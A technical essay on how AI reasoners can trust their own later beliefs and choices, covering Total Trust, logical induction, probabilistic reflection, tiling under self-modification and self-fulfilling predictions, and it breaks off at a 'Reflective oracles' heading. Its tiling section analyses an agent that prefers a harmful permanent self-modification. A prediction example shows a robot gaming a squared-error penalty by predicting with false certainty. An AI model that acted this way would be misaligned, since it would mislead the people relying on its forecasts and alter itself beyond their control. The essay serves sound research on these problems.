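The rule needs adjusting if you know something the expert doesn't. Suppose the sweeper is an excellent judge of doors and has credence 0.9 that door 4 is open, but the delivery robot has just seen the caretaker lock it. The delivery robot should adopt the sweeper's credence conditional on the caretaker having locked the door, say 0.05.

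A harder problem arises with experts who doubt their own reliability. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call an expert modest if it is less than certain that its opinions are the ones worth deferring to. Suppose an expert holds one of two sets of opinions, a or b, but isn't sure which. If it holds a, it has credence 0.7 that it holds a. You now learn that it does hold a. The rule tells you to adopt all its opinions, including that credence of 0.7, but given what you have just learned, your credence must be 1. So nobody can consistently obey the rule while thinking the expert might be modest.

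The usual repair, New Reflection, is to adopt the opinions that the expert would have if it also learned which opinions it holds. That removes the inconsistency, but the repaired rule is too weak. Suppose an adviser holds one of two sets of opinions, a or b, and whichever it holds, it has credence 0.8 that it holds the other. Once it learns which it holds, it is no longer mistaken, so New Reflection allows you to treat it as an expert. But if it had to bet on which opinions it holds, it would always lose. If you think a and b are equally likely, the adviser also passes the averaging test, because its possible credences that it holds a, 0.2 and 0.8, average to your own credence of 0.5.

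Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to someone means preferring to let them make any decision for you, using their opinions instead of yours. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition called Total Trust. For any quantity X, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the payoff of a bet, and any number t:

> your estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, is at least t

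An estimate is an average weighted by credences, and a proposition is treated as a quantity that is 1 if true and 0 if false. The condition implies the same condition with "at most" in both places. It is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as your own on any reasonable measure of accuracy.

Dorst and colleagues show that the condition has to cover quantities as well as propositions. In their example, you assign probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27 to three possibilities. A bet pays 29 in the first, −3 in the second and −13 in the third, so you expect to lose 0.26. The expert would accept the bet in all three, even though you satisfy an earlier version of the condition that covers only propositions.

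Total Trust doesn't require your credence to match the average of the expert's possible credences. Suppose again that you think a and b equally likely, but this time the expert has credence 0.9 in a if a is true and 0.8 in b if b is true. The expert is closer to the truth than you in both cases, so you should prefer to let it decide. But the average of its possible credences in a is (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55, while your credence in a is 0.5.

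A later self can be an expert of this kind. In an example from Zollman and Dorst, an agent knows that it will become certain of heads if a fair coin lands heads, and that it will fail to update its credence of 0.5 if the coin lands tails. Its expected later credence in heads is 0.75, which violates the averaging rule. If the later self doesn't know its own credences, it can't infer from its uncertainty that the coin landed tails. The present agent can still trust this later self, which will be better informed after heads and no worse informed after tails.

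Whether a bookie can exploit the agent depends on the betting arrangements. If the agent always posts its credences as prices, and knows that it does, then it can infer from a posted price of $0.50 that the coin landed tails. Either it makes this inference and stops violating Reflection, or the bookie can profit. If the bookie has to fix the bets and their prices in advance, the agent is safe. This fits Dorst and colleagues' result that a fixed set of options can guarantee an agent a loss only if the agent does not value its later opinions in their sense.

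Most experts know about only some subjects, so the post *local trust* applies the condition to one subject at a time. Alice, a forecaster, gives a 0%, 25%, 75% or 100% chance of rain. If you learn that she gives at least 75%, your credence in rain becomes 75%. If you learn that she gives exactly 75%, it becomes 70%, because you think she is slightly overconfident at that level. If you had to choose before hearing her forecast, you would still let her decide any bet on rain for you rather than decide it yourself. Once you have heard it, your corrected figure of 70% is better than both her forecast and your original credence. In a more extreme example from the discussion of the post, Alice's credence is always 60% or 40%, and you become certain of rain if you hear 60% and certain of no rain if you hear 40%. You would still let her bet for you, though you think she is massively underconfident.

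### Later selves and strangers

None of these conditions depends on whether the expert is you. Total Trust depends only on how the expert's estimates relate to the truth. Briggs's conditions concern what the later believer will learn and how it will respond, so a stranger can meet them as well as a later self can.

They are easier to take for granted in one's own case. Suppose a stranger looks at the same blurry image of door 4 and reasons flawlessly, but starts with credence 0.5 that the door is locked. If the door looks locked, the stranger's credence will rise to 0.8. The robot started at 0.3, so on learning the stranger's new credence, it should move only to 0.63. It can copy its own later credence without this correction because its later self starts from the same 0.3, unless that self has lost its memory of the starting point. It could also copy the credence of a stranger who started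 from 0.3.

Christensen argued that a conflict between your present and later beliefs is no worse than a conflict between two people's beliefs. Briggs disagrees, because inference and planning would be impossible if a person's beliefs at different times cohered no better than the beliefs of strangers. This seems a good reason for an agent to update by a rule it accepts in advance, but it isn't a reason to believe a later self that has broken the rule. In practice, the robot can often prevent its later self from going wrong, for example by refusing a faulty update, while it may have no such influence on the sweeper. But once the faulty update is certain to happen, the robot should discount its later self's opinion about the door just as it would discount the sweeper's.

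### Believing something because one will believe it

An agent that adopts credence 0.93 in a claim today only because it predicts having that credence tomorrow can make its own prediction come true. The Reflection principle doesn't rule out this loop with 0.93 or any other value, because it requires only that the agent's credence today match the credence it expects to have tomorrow.

Briggs's conditions prevent this if the agent applies them before it changes its mind. Suppose its present credence in the claim is 0.4 and it expects to learn nothing relevant by tomorrow. If it updates correctly, its credence tomorrow will also be 0.4. If it predicts a credence of 0.93, it is therefore predicting that it will update incorrectly, and D is 0.53. Correcting for D leaves its present credence at 0.4.

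The averaging rule also explains when such a prediction is harmless. If everything the agent might see inside an unopened box would leave its credence in the claim at 0.9 or more, the average is at least 0.9, so its present credence should be too. The agent could have reached this conclusion without considering its later self.

Two agents can also create such a loop. If the delivery robot and the sweeper each adopt whatever credence they expect the other to have, they can agree on any number without either looking at the door. To break the loop, at least one of them must base its credence on something besides the other's opinion. The loop is harder to judge if adopting the belief would help make it true, as when a patient's confidence speeds recovery, because the prediction is then partly evidence for the claim itself.

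## Can a computing reasoner hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs?

The delivery robot's credence at noon will be the output of a program. If the robot knew the program and all its inputs, it could in principle calculate at 9:00 what that credence will be. In practice the calculation might take until noon or longer, so the robot has to guess. Ordinary probability theory doesn't cover such guesses, because it assumes that a reasoner has already finished every calculation.

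Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, illustrate the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. The laws of probability require at least as much credence in a consequence as in whatever implies it, so a reasoner who obeys them must be as sure of this digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the reasoner must give it credence 0. The sensible credence for someone who hasn't worked out the digit is about 0.1, which violates the laws of probability in both cases.

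A reasoner can reduce its uncertainty about a digit of π just by thinking for longer, because that uncertainty is logical. Uncertainty about a coin toss is empirical, and more thinking won't remove it. An agent's uncertainty about its own later beliefs can be of both kinds. Before the delivery robot checked a blurry camera image, it didn't know what its later credence would be because it hadn't seen the image. But even a robot that knew every pixel in advance might not know what its vision program would output.

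The usual betting arguments don't help either. Suppose a reasoner has credence 0.1 that the digit is a 7 and sells, for $0.10, a ticket that pays $1 if it is. A bookie who has calculated that the digit is a 7 can buy the ticket and make a certain profit of $0.90. To be safe from every such bookie, the reasoner would already have to know every logical fact.

### The reflection scheme of 2013

An ideal agent with only yes-or-no beliefs can't have a consistent attitude to the diagonal sentence D, which is true exactly when the agent does not believe it. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that an agent with degrees of belief can avoid this problem if its beliefs about those degrees are allowed to be very slightly inexact. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called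 the result a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences.

Their reasoner is still logically ideal. As *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains, its credences must be coherent, which means that they come from some way of spreading probability over the possible interpretations of its language. The credence Cr(φ) is then the total probability of the interpretations in which φ is true. The language also contains a symbol for Cr, so that its sentences can be about the reasoner's own credences. One might want the reasoner to satisfy the following condition for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

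> a < Cr(φ) < b if and only if Cr("a < Cr(φ) < b") = 1

No coherent reasoner can do this. Let G be equivalent to "my credence in G is below 1". If the reasoner's credence in G is below 1, it must be certain of that, and so certain of G. If its credence in G is 1, it is certain that its credence is below 1, and by the condition it must then be below 1. Christiano and his colleagues therefore kept only one direction:

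> if a < Cr(φ) < b, then Cr("a < Cr(φ) < b") = 1

This condition uses open intervals, which leave out their own endpoints. To see why that matters, take a sentence H equivalent to "my credence in H is below 0.3":

- If the reasoner's credence in H is below 0.3, it is certain of that. It is then certain of H, so its credence is 1, which is a contradiction.
- If its credence is above 0.3, it is certain of that too. It is then certain that H is false, so its credence is 0, which is again a contradiction.
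- If its credence is exactly 0.3, it must be certain that its credence lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and within every narrower open interval around 0.3. But no open interval that contains 0.3 stops at 0.3, so the condition doesn't force the reasoner to take a view on whether its credence is below 0.3.

The reasoner can therefore have credence 0.3 that it is just below the threshold and 0.7 that it is not, as credence 0.3 in H requires. H is false, but the reasoner's error about its own credence is smaller than any positive fraction. In the discussion of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the post that introduced the scheme to LessWrong, one of the reasoner's designers considered this a small drawback and added that he never relies on exact comparisons of decimal numbers when he writes code.

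The condition also implies that if the reasoner gives any credence above 0 to the claim that its credence in φ is between a and b, inclusive, then that claim is true.

The proof that such a reasoner exists has four steps:

1. Consider all the coherent credence functions that give credence 1 to the axioms of some background theory, such as set theory.
2. For each function, list the true statements about it of the form "the credence in φ is between a and b".
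3. Match the function with every function that is certain of everything on this list.
4. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem gives conditions under which some function is among its own matches, and this way of matching satisfies them. A function that matches itself is certain of the true interval statements about itself.

This proves that the function exists but provides no way to compute it. The reasoner can be right about each of its credences, but it can't be certain that it is right about all of them, since a contradiction would follow.

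For these reasons the scheme did not give agents a way to trust their successors. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* notes that it still lacked a version that a computer could run and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it. Besides the procrastination paradox, which the scheme comes close to reproducing, a reader found a problem that arises in a single decision. Suppose G is now equivalent to "my credence in G is below 0.1", so that the agent's credence in G is 0.1. Action A has utility 10 if G is false and 0 if G is true, and action B has utility 5. A's expected utility is 9, but the scheme allows an agent that is certain to choose B because it thinks that G would probably be true if it chose A. This agent gives credence 0 both to choosing A and to choosing A with G true. The scheme requires it to believe that both credences are tiny but doesn't constrain its beliefs about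 their ratio, which it uses to evaluate A.

*How to express self-referential probability* takes another approach, based on Saul Kripke's theory of truth. For some sentences, this approach may establish only that the probability is somewhere from 0 to 1.

### Credences as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues drop the assumption that the reasoner has finished thinking. Their reasoner assigns credences to a finite number of sentences each day and revises them the next. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. The reasoner has to reach sensible credences well before the proofs arrive.

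"Logical Induction" treats each credence as a price. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and a reasoner with credence 0.3 in φ will buy or sell shares at $0.30. A trader is a program that takes the prices so far and outputs, each day, how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell. The paper considers only traders whose computing time for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and whose orders change only slightly when a price changes slightly.

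Many of a trader's shares will be in sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value the trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that fits what the theorem prover has proved so far. A trader exploits the market if, over time, these values rise without limit but never fall below some fixed level. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

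Suppose the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stays at $0.30 for every n, though only about one such sentence in ten is true. A trader that sells one share each day receives $0.30 per share and pays out $1 on about one share in ten, for an average profit of $0.20 per share. So the price has to approach $0.10, unless some efficient method can predict the digits, in which case the price has to reflect that method's predictions.

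Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can generate such prices. Their algorithm keeps each trader within a budget, combines the traders into one large trader, and looks for prices at which the large trader has almost nothing to gain. This also relies on a fixed-point theorem, Brouwer's. But the algorithm needs only an approximate fixed point for finitely many sentences each day, and a program can find one by searching.

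In this framework, φ and "my credence in φ today is above 0.7" are separate sentences with separate prices, as the three-rule proposal for artificial agents requires. The definition does not link the two prices. The reasoner learns the link because a trader could profit from any lasting mismatch.

### What a logical inductor knows about its present credences

Suppose that on day n the delivery robot receives a new delivery list. Let φₙ be "the route planner will find a route under one kilometre for list n", which is a claim about what a program will output. Write Crₙ for the robot's credences on day n. By the theorem on introspection, for any limits a and b there are margins δₙ and εₙ that shrink towards 0 as n grows, such that:

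> if a + δₙ < Crₙ(φₙ) < b − δₙ, then Crₙ("a < Crₙ(φₙ) < b") > 1 − εₙ
>
> if Crₙ(φₙ) is below a − δₙ or above b + δₙ, then Crₙ("a < Crₙ(φₙ) < b") < εₙ

The robot becomes almost certain of true statements about the range its credence lies in, and almost certain that false ones are false, except when its credence is very close to an end of the range. Suppose the range runs from a = 0.7 to b = 0.9, and δₙ is 0.01. A robot with credence 0.72 in φₙ is then almost certain that its credence is in the range, and a robot with credence 0.68 is almost certain that its credence is not. At 0.698, which is below the range by less than δₙ, the theorem guarantees nothing. This is an approximate version of positive and negative introspection, and the region where it can fail gets narrower with time.

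Garrabrant and colleagues also define expected values for quantities that a calculation determines. On day n, the expected value Eₙ(X) of a quantity X between 0 and 1 is the average of the n credences in "X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n" and so on, up to "X > (n − 1)/n". If the robot is certain on day 4 that X is 0.6, these credences are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the expected value is 0.75. The rounding error is at most 1/n, so it disappears with time. With this definition, they prove:

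> Crₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Crₙ(φₙ)")

The sign ≈ means the difference between the two sides shrinks to 0 as n grows, so the robot's estimate of its own credence eventually agrees with that credence.

### "Today's price of this sentence is below 0.5"

For each day n, let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below $0.50". If the price is below $0.50, the sentence is true and each share pays $1, so traders should buy. If the price is $0.50 or more, the sentence is false and the shares are worthless, so traders should sell. A trader that could buy one share at any price below $0.50 and sell one at any other price would therefore have a profitable trade at every price.

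The rule against sudden changes excludes this trader. Suppose instead that a trader buys one share at $0.49 or less, sells one at $0.51 or more, and changes its order steadily in between. At $0.495 it buys half a share, and at $0.50 it does nothing. If it is the only trader, the price can settle at $0.50. But χₙ is then false every day, so the shares priced at $0.50 are worthless.

Now suppose that a second trader notices this and starts to sell a tenth of a share each day. Its sale moves the price below the threshold, to $0.499, where the two orders cancel. At that price χₙ is true, so the second trader receives about 5 cents and has to pay out 10.

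Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ approaches $0.50 as n grows, so closely that no efficient trader can tell in advance which side of $0.50 it will be on. If the price were always on the same side, traders would learn this and profit. If the sentence has a threshold of 0.8 instead, the price approaches $0.80, and the sentence looks 80% likely to be true by every efficient test.

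The next day, the reasoner can start calculating the old price exactly, because that price is now fixed and the calculation only takes time. Perlis's suggestion that an agent can at best look back on its earlier beliefs therefore holds here for the exact value. A logical inductor can know its present credence in χₙ to within a small margin, but it may learn only later whether that credence was above or below the threshold.

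### What it expects to believe later

Let m be a later day that depends on n, such as 2n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that:

> Crₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Crₘ(φₙ)")

The robot's credence in φₙ today approximately equals the credence it expects to have on day m. This is the averaging rule that follows from van Fraassen's Reflection principle, extended to changes that come from thinking as well as from evidence. It holds because a trader could otherwise profit from a kind of arbitrage. If today's prices were regularly lower than the prices the robot expected later, the trader could buy shares today and sell them back on day m.

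The theorem on self-trust concerns what the robot should think if it learns that its later credence will be high. Let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Let S be a soft indicator of whether the later credence exceeds p, which is 0 at or below p, 1 once the credence is clearly above p, and rises steadily in between. Then:

> Eₙ("1(φₙ) × S") ≳ p × Eₙ("S")

The sign ≳ means that the left side is at least as large as the right, apart from an error that shrinks to 0. If we divide both sides by the expected value of S, we find that, roughly, the robot's credence in φₙ, given that its later credence will be above p, is at least p. Suppose the robot thinks φₙ is unlikely, but has credence 0.2 that it will later be more than 95% confident of it. Then it must have credence of at least about 0.19 that it will be that confident and that φₙ is true.

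This has the same form as Total Trust, the condition Dorst and colleagues proposed for deferring to an expert. Another theorem extends it from sentences to quantities, such as the value of a bundle of goods.

The soft indicator is necessary because of sentences like "my credence in this sentence on day m will be below 0.5". If the later credence is 0.5 or more, this sentence is false, so the robot's credence in it given that information should be about 0. A version of the theorem with a sharp threshold would wrongly require at least 0.5. Given that the later credence will be *extremely close* to 0.5, the robot's credence should be roughly 0.5. Van Fraassen's formula fails for this sentence because it specifies the later credence exactly.

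Logical inductors also develop some trust in formal theories without being blocked by Löb's theorem. A logical inductor working with Peano arithmetic becomes nearly certain that the theory has no proof of a contradiction within a million symbols, or within any number of symbols that a program can specify. It learns this from experience rather than by proof. Its credence in the general statement "Peano arithmetic is consistent" never settles at 1, because the axioms neither prove nor refute that statement.

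All these theorems about later credences assume that the same algorithm will produce them, so they don't apply to a robot whose noon update replaces its prices with an old map. A logical inductor could still form opinions about what the altered program will output, since that is another calculation, but it would have no special reason to agree with the output. The theorems therefore already include the premise that the three-rule proposal requires about how the later belief will arise, namely that it will come from the continuation of the same algorithm.

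### How far the guarantees go

The theorems describe what happens as n grows without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that they have only poor bounds on how fast the errors shrink, and call their algorithm ultimately impractical. A robot can't use the introspection theorem to find out whether its margin δₙ is small today or will be only after a billion years. The guarantee covers a series of similar sentences, such as one for each delivery list, and not any single sentence on a particular day.

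The algorithm also can't concentrate on the sentences that matter for the robot's next decision, and it uses computing power very inefficiently. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, add that the way it updates its credences is not very transparent. Knowing that some traders had gained money and others had lost it would tell a designer little about why the robot had changed its mind.

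Demski and his co-authors point out in *Understanding Trust* that a logical inductor's early credences can be almost anything, because it has not yet had time to compute much. They also describe a limit on its self-knowledge. On any given day, a logical inductor assigns credences to a finite number of sentences, and a sentence listing all those credences would be much longer than any sentence on the list. The inductor can therefore have accurate beliefs about each of its credences, but no belief about the whole list. Sam Eisenstat has proposed an extension, Bayesian Logical Induction, that also assigns credences to such long sentences.

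### From trusting beliefs to trusting choices

A robot that trusts its later credences still has to decide whether to leave a choice open for its later self, or to fix that choice now by changing its own code. The 2018 post *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* tries to show that an agent that maximises expected utility, and has credences like those of a logical inductor, would go on building agents that do the same. It makes four assumptions:

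- The agent expects as much from "I take whichever action I choose" as from the particular action it will in fact choose.
- The environment is fair, so that learning which action the agent takes is not bad news about the results of that action.
- If some other program seems likely to choose better, the agent can work out that program's next move and copy it, without having to turn itself into the program.
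- The agent trusts its later estimates even when it reasons under the supposition that it will take a particular action.

To illustrate the need for copying, the post describes an agent that gets a reward for doing the hamster dance but isn't sure of the steps. If the agent can't find out what a competent dancing program would do next, it has a reason to become that program.

The argument doesn't work for actual logical inductors because it needs exact equalities, and theirs are only approximate. It also fails if the agent sometimes tries actions at random, but an agent that never does so may have no sensible estimates for actions it never takes. The post says the assumption about trust is false in general. Its writer expected the assumption to hold when the later self is sure to know which action the agent took, but became less confident of this in the discussion that followed.

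*Understanding Trust* (2025) starts from another theory of choice, Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. In the version relevant here, the agent decides on one situation at a time, which can go wrong if it has to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button twice, and on the second try it knows which try it is on but has forgotten its first press. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it has credence q that its other press is red, green is worth 10(1 − q) dollars in expectation and red is worth 5q. It will therefore choose red whenever q is above two thirds, and would do better if it modified itself to plan both presses together.

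Demski and his co-authors first prove that the agent won't prefer to modify itself if it never faces such traps. They find this unsatisfying, because the agent then trusts its decisions by assumption and not because of anything it knows about how it makes them. In their main theorem, the agent reasons about its own method of choosing. Suppose the robot is considering a modification that will make it take the corridor when it leaves the post room this afternoon. The argument that it has no reason to prefer this goes as follows:

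1. The modification is worth exactly as much as a pretended modification that looks the same from outside, given that the robot will take the corridor anyway. This is a fairness assumption, since it means that nobody rewards or punishes the rewiring itself.
2. That is worth no more than the best possible combination of an unmodified action now and a route this afternoon.
3. The robot expects at least as much as this if it supposes only that its route this afternoon will be "the one that belongs to the best combination", without supposing which route that is.
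4. The robot is certain that the route that looks best on its own this afternoon is the one that belongs to the best combination.
5. The robot is certain that it will choose the route that looks best on its own this afternoon. The supposition in step 3 therefore tells it nothing new, and it can get the same value now from an action that modifies nothing.

Step 3 is the most demanding, because the robot may not have worked out which route its decision rule will select. Suppose the rule selects the corridor, but the robot doesn't know this yet. It values "I take the corridor" at 9 and every other route at less, but values "I take whichever route the rule selects" at only 8. Fixing the corridor now then looks better by 1 than leaving the choice open. A robot that knew every logical fact would value both at 9. So the theorem again assumes that the robot has finished calculating, an assumption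 that logical induction was meant to remove.

The argument also uses nested expected values, so it needs an agent that can assign credences to claims about its own credences. Demski and his co-authors note that the 2013 scheme would allow this, but that no computer can run it. Logical induction can run on a computer, but it works badly with updateless choice, because the agent would act on commitments that suited its arbitrary early credences. They conjecture that Eisenstat's extension, with some further conditions, would support a more realistic theorem.

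### Approximate knowledge of a later choice

A later draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, replaces the exact knowledge in step 3 with approximate knowledge. If the robot undervalues its own later choice by at most ε, it can prefer a modification by at most ε. In the corridor example, ε is 1. The draft shows that the error does not grow in the remaining steps.

The draft then tries to show that learning shrinks the error. Its agent faces similar decisions repeatedly and tests rules that each specify a combination of actions and a predicted payoff. If its records of the payoffs are accurate enough, the average amount by which its payoff falls short of the best combination's tends to 0. Where the best combination is better than the others by a definite margin, the share of rounds in which the agent chooses another one also tends to 0. The draft treats errors in the other steps similarly and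 adds them up.

The main theorem still needs assumptions about how the agent's choices are related. An example in the draft shows why, with these payoffs for two present actions and two later responses:

| Present action | Payoff with later response 1 | Payoff with later response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A is better than B whichever response follows. But if the agent believes that it will give response 2 if it takes A and response 1 if it takes B, it values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8, and chooses B. The draft excludes this case by assuming either that one choice carries no information about the other or that the action the agent actually takes is best whichever response follows, or by requiring the agent to explore its options.

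The draft also argues that the agent doesn't need an endless series of beliefs about its beliefs, because it can act on its current estimate of each action's value without a further credence about whether that estimate is accurate. This seems right for an agent that chooses by its present estimates. But those estimates depend on what the agent will do later, so it still needs beliefs about its own future actions.

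A more serious difficulty is that the guarantee concerns an average over many rounds. An agent that strongly preferred a harmful modification in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on would do so only seven times in the first million rounds, and its average error would still tend to 0. But if the modification is permanent, acting on that preference once would do lasting harm. Exploration doesn't remove this risk, since trying out a permanent modification means making it. Demski and his co-authors had already noted that an agent can't learn how good such a modification is by observing its results, because it will never have seen all of them.

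## What happens when a prediction of belief or action changes what it predicts?

Suppose the delivery robot predicts every morning how likely it is to make an extra trip to the third floor that afternoon. It sets aside battery charge in proportion to the predicted probability, p, and it is more likely to go if it has more charge. Its actual chance of making the trip is 0.2 + 0.6p. A prediction of 0.9 is therefore too high, because the chance is then 0.74, and a prediction of 0.1 is too low, because the chance is then 0.26. The only accurate prediction is 0.5, the solution of p = 0.2 + 0.6p.

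A fixed point is a value that a rule leaves unchanged. The robot can find this one by correcting its prediction several times before it sets aside any charge. A first guess of 0.9 becomes 0.74, then 0.644, then about 0.586, and each correction removes 40% of the remaining error.

Rewarding the robot for accuracy may not lead it to predict 0.5. A common penalty is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the robot goes and 0 if it doesn't. A prediction of 0.5 always gets a penalty of 0.25. A prediction of 0 gets a penalty of 1 on the one day in five when the robot goes anyway, and no penalty on the other days, for an average of 0.2. A prediction of 1 has the same average penalty. A robot that picks its predictions to minimise the penalty will therefore predict with certainty and be wrong one day in five. It makes itself easier to predict, much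 as Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent arranges its own observations.

### Several accurate predictions, or none

Other rules have more than one fixed point, or none.

| Chance of acting, given the prediction p | Accurate predictions |
|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.6p | 0.5 |
| 0.1 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| p | Every p |
| 1 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | None |

Under the rule in the second row, the robot can't find out which prediction is right by studying itself, because each is right once the robot adopts it. It has to choose one, and it can reasonably choose by the results. If the trip is worth making, 0.9 is the better prediction and just as accurate as 0.1. Under the rule in the first row, the robot's chance of going would rise to 0.8 if it predicted 1, but it would then believe something false. The third row is the loop in which an agent believes something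 only because it predicts that it will, and any prediction there would be accurate.

A security robot might follow the rule in the last row, patrolling the basement exactly when it doesn't expect to, so that intruders who read its forecasts can't plan around them. If it forecasts 0.3, it certainly goes, and if it forecasts 0.7, it certainly stays. The rule turns the diagonal sentence into an action. A colleague who sees the forecast can predict the patrol perfectly. The robot can make the same prediction, as long as it doesn't feed the result back into the forecast. But the forecast that determines whether it patrols can't be accurate.

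Only a rule with a jump can leave an agent without any accurate prediction. If small changes in the forecast p cause only small changes in the chance of acting, that chance is at least p when p is 0 and at most p when p is 1, so the two must be equal for some p from 0 to 1. Suppose the security robot's chance of going falls steadily from 1 at a forecast of 0.49 to 0 at a forecast of 0.51. Then 0.5 is accurate. Repeatedly replacing the forecast with the chance it produces won't find 0.5, because a forecast of 0.499 gives a chance of 0.55, and a forecast of 0.55 gives 0. The robot has to solve for the forecast that equals the chance it produces. The robot could also keep the jump and toss a fair coin when the forecast is exactly 0.5, which would make that forecast accurate.

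### Two robots that predict each other

Now suppose the delivery robot shares a corridor with the sweeper. The delivery robot prefers an empty corridor, so its chance of using this one is 1 − 0.5s, where s is its credence that the sweeper will be there. The sweeper looks for dropped packaging, so its chance is 0.25 + 0.5d, where d is its credence that the delivery robot will be there. Both predictions are accurate only if d is 0.7 and s is 0.6. Each robot's behaviour depends on its own prediction of the other, so to predict the sweeper, the delivery robot has to predict what the sweeper predicts about it.

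The delivery robot can solve these equations if it knows both rules. But usually it has to model the sweeper, and that model includes the sweeper's model of the delivery robot, which includes a model of the sweeper, and so on without end.

Engineers usually model beliefs about beliefs only to a finite depth. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard model of planning for an agent that can't observe the state of the world directly. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities after every action and observation, and uses them to plan. In an interactive POMDP, the possible states also include models of the other agents. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) explain in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* that some of these models are simple machines without beliefs, while others have beliefs and preferences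 and choose rationally. To update a model of the second kind, the agent works out what the modelled agent would have done, what it would then have observed, and how its beliefs would have changed.

A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about other agents' level-0 beliefs, and each higher level adds beliefs about other agents' beliefs at the level below.

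A program may be unable to represent even finitely nested beliefs completely. If the world has finitely many states, a level-0 belief is a list of numbers, and a level-1 belief is a function that applies to such lists. A level-2 belief assigns probabilities to functions, which a machine generally has to store as programs. But two different programs can compute the same function, and no program can always tell whether they do. According to Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, these deeper beliefs are only partial recursive functions, so a program that computes them will never produce an answer for some inputs. The robot may therefore have a credence about most of the beliefs the sweeper could hold but none about others.

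The amount of computation is usually a more pressing problem, because the number of models grows exponentially with the level of nesting. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz reduce it by sampling. Their program draws a sample of possible states, moves each one forward in time, weights it by how well it fits the latest observation, and draws a new sample according to the weights. But every modelled agent needs its own sample, so with 100 draws at each level, one level takes 100 draws, two levels take 10,000 and three take a million. Their error bounds cover only one level of nesting.

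How much the cut-off matters depends on the situation. In the corridor example, suppose the innermost model assumes that the delivery robot uses the corridor half the time. A sweeper that believes this has a chance of 0.5, and a delivery robot that predicts this sweeper has a chance of 0.75. The delivery robot's chance is about 0.69 two levels further out and about 0.70 two levels beyond that, which is close to the exact answer.

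In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Two robots choosing between a north and a south corridor are in the same position if the sweeper wants to be in the same corridor as the delivery robot, which wants to be alone. If the delivery robot expects the sweeper to go north, it goes south. A sweeper that predicts this also goes south, a delivery robot that predicts the sweeper's move goes north, and so on. Adding levels of prediction never settles the choice, so the robots' behaviour depends on the level at which an engineer arbitrarily stopped.

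The cut-off also causes mistakes, because an agent at level 3 models other agents as level 2 at most. If both robots are at level 3, each is wrong about the other, and neither can consider that the other might reason as deeply as it does.

### Mistaken models of oneself

*Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2014) represents such models as a graph. An influence diagram shows how chance events, decisions and payoffs depend on one another. The network contains several of these diagrams, called blocks, each describing one way of seeing the situation. A variable called the Mod node represents which block an agent thinks someone is using to make a decision. The agent can be uncertain about which block that is, and the decision can be the agent's own.

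In one of their examples, a toothpaste company first decides whether to advertise and then whether to increase production. The chance of high sales is 0.5 without an advertisement and 0.7 with one. But the executives know that once they have advertised, they will believe that the chance is 0.9. With the payoffs that Gal and Pfeffer give, this bias does no harm, because increasing production after advertising is the right choice anyway. The example works as they intend if the loss from advertising, increasing production and then selling little is 120 instead of 70:

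| Plan | Expected payoff | Payoff the biased company expects |
|---|---|---|
| Don't advertise, keep production the same | 15 | 15 |
| Advertise, keep production the same | 23 | 41 |
| Advertise, increase production | 13 | 51 |

An unbiased company would advertise and keep production the same. The biased company would increase production after advertising, so it does better not to advertise. For each decision, Gal and Pfeffer therefore calculate both the best response, which is what the agent should do given its beliefs in that block, and the strategy it will actually play. The first block describes a company that foresees its own mistake, and the second describes the company after it has advertised, when it wrongly believes it is choosing well. The delivery robot needs the same two descriptions to plan around its noon self and the old map.

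The network can also contain a loop between two agents. In a baseball example, one manager, Bob, thinks that a runner is slow and that the other manager, Alice, thinks he is fast. Bob also thinks that Alice models him as reasoning this way. Two blocks that refer to each other are enough to represent this endless regress. But Gal and Pfeffer forbid self-loops, in which an agent models itself as using a second block for a decision, and the second block models it as using the first. They solve a network by converting it into one large diagram, where a self-loop would make the agent's belief about its decision depend on itself. A loop between two agents doesn't cause this problem, because it passes through choices that the method solves for. So their language can represent a robot that is wrong about itself, but not a loop that consists only of the robot's predictions about itself.

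Gal and Pfeffer also used a network to play rock-paper-scissors, and it beat the best programs from an earlier competition.

### Reflective oracles

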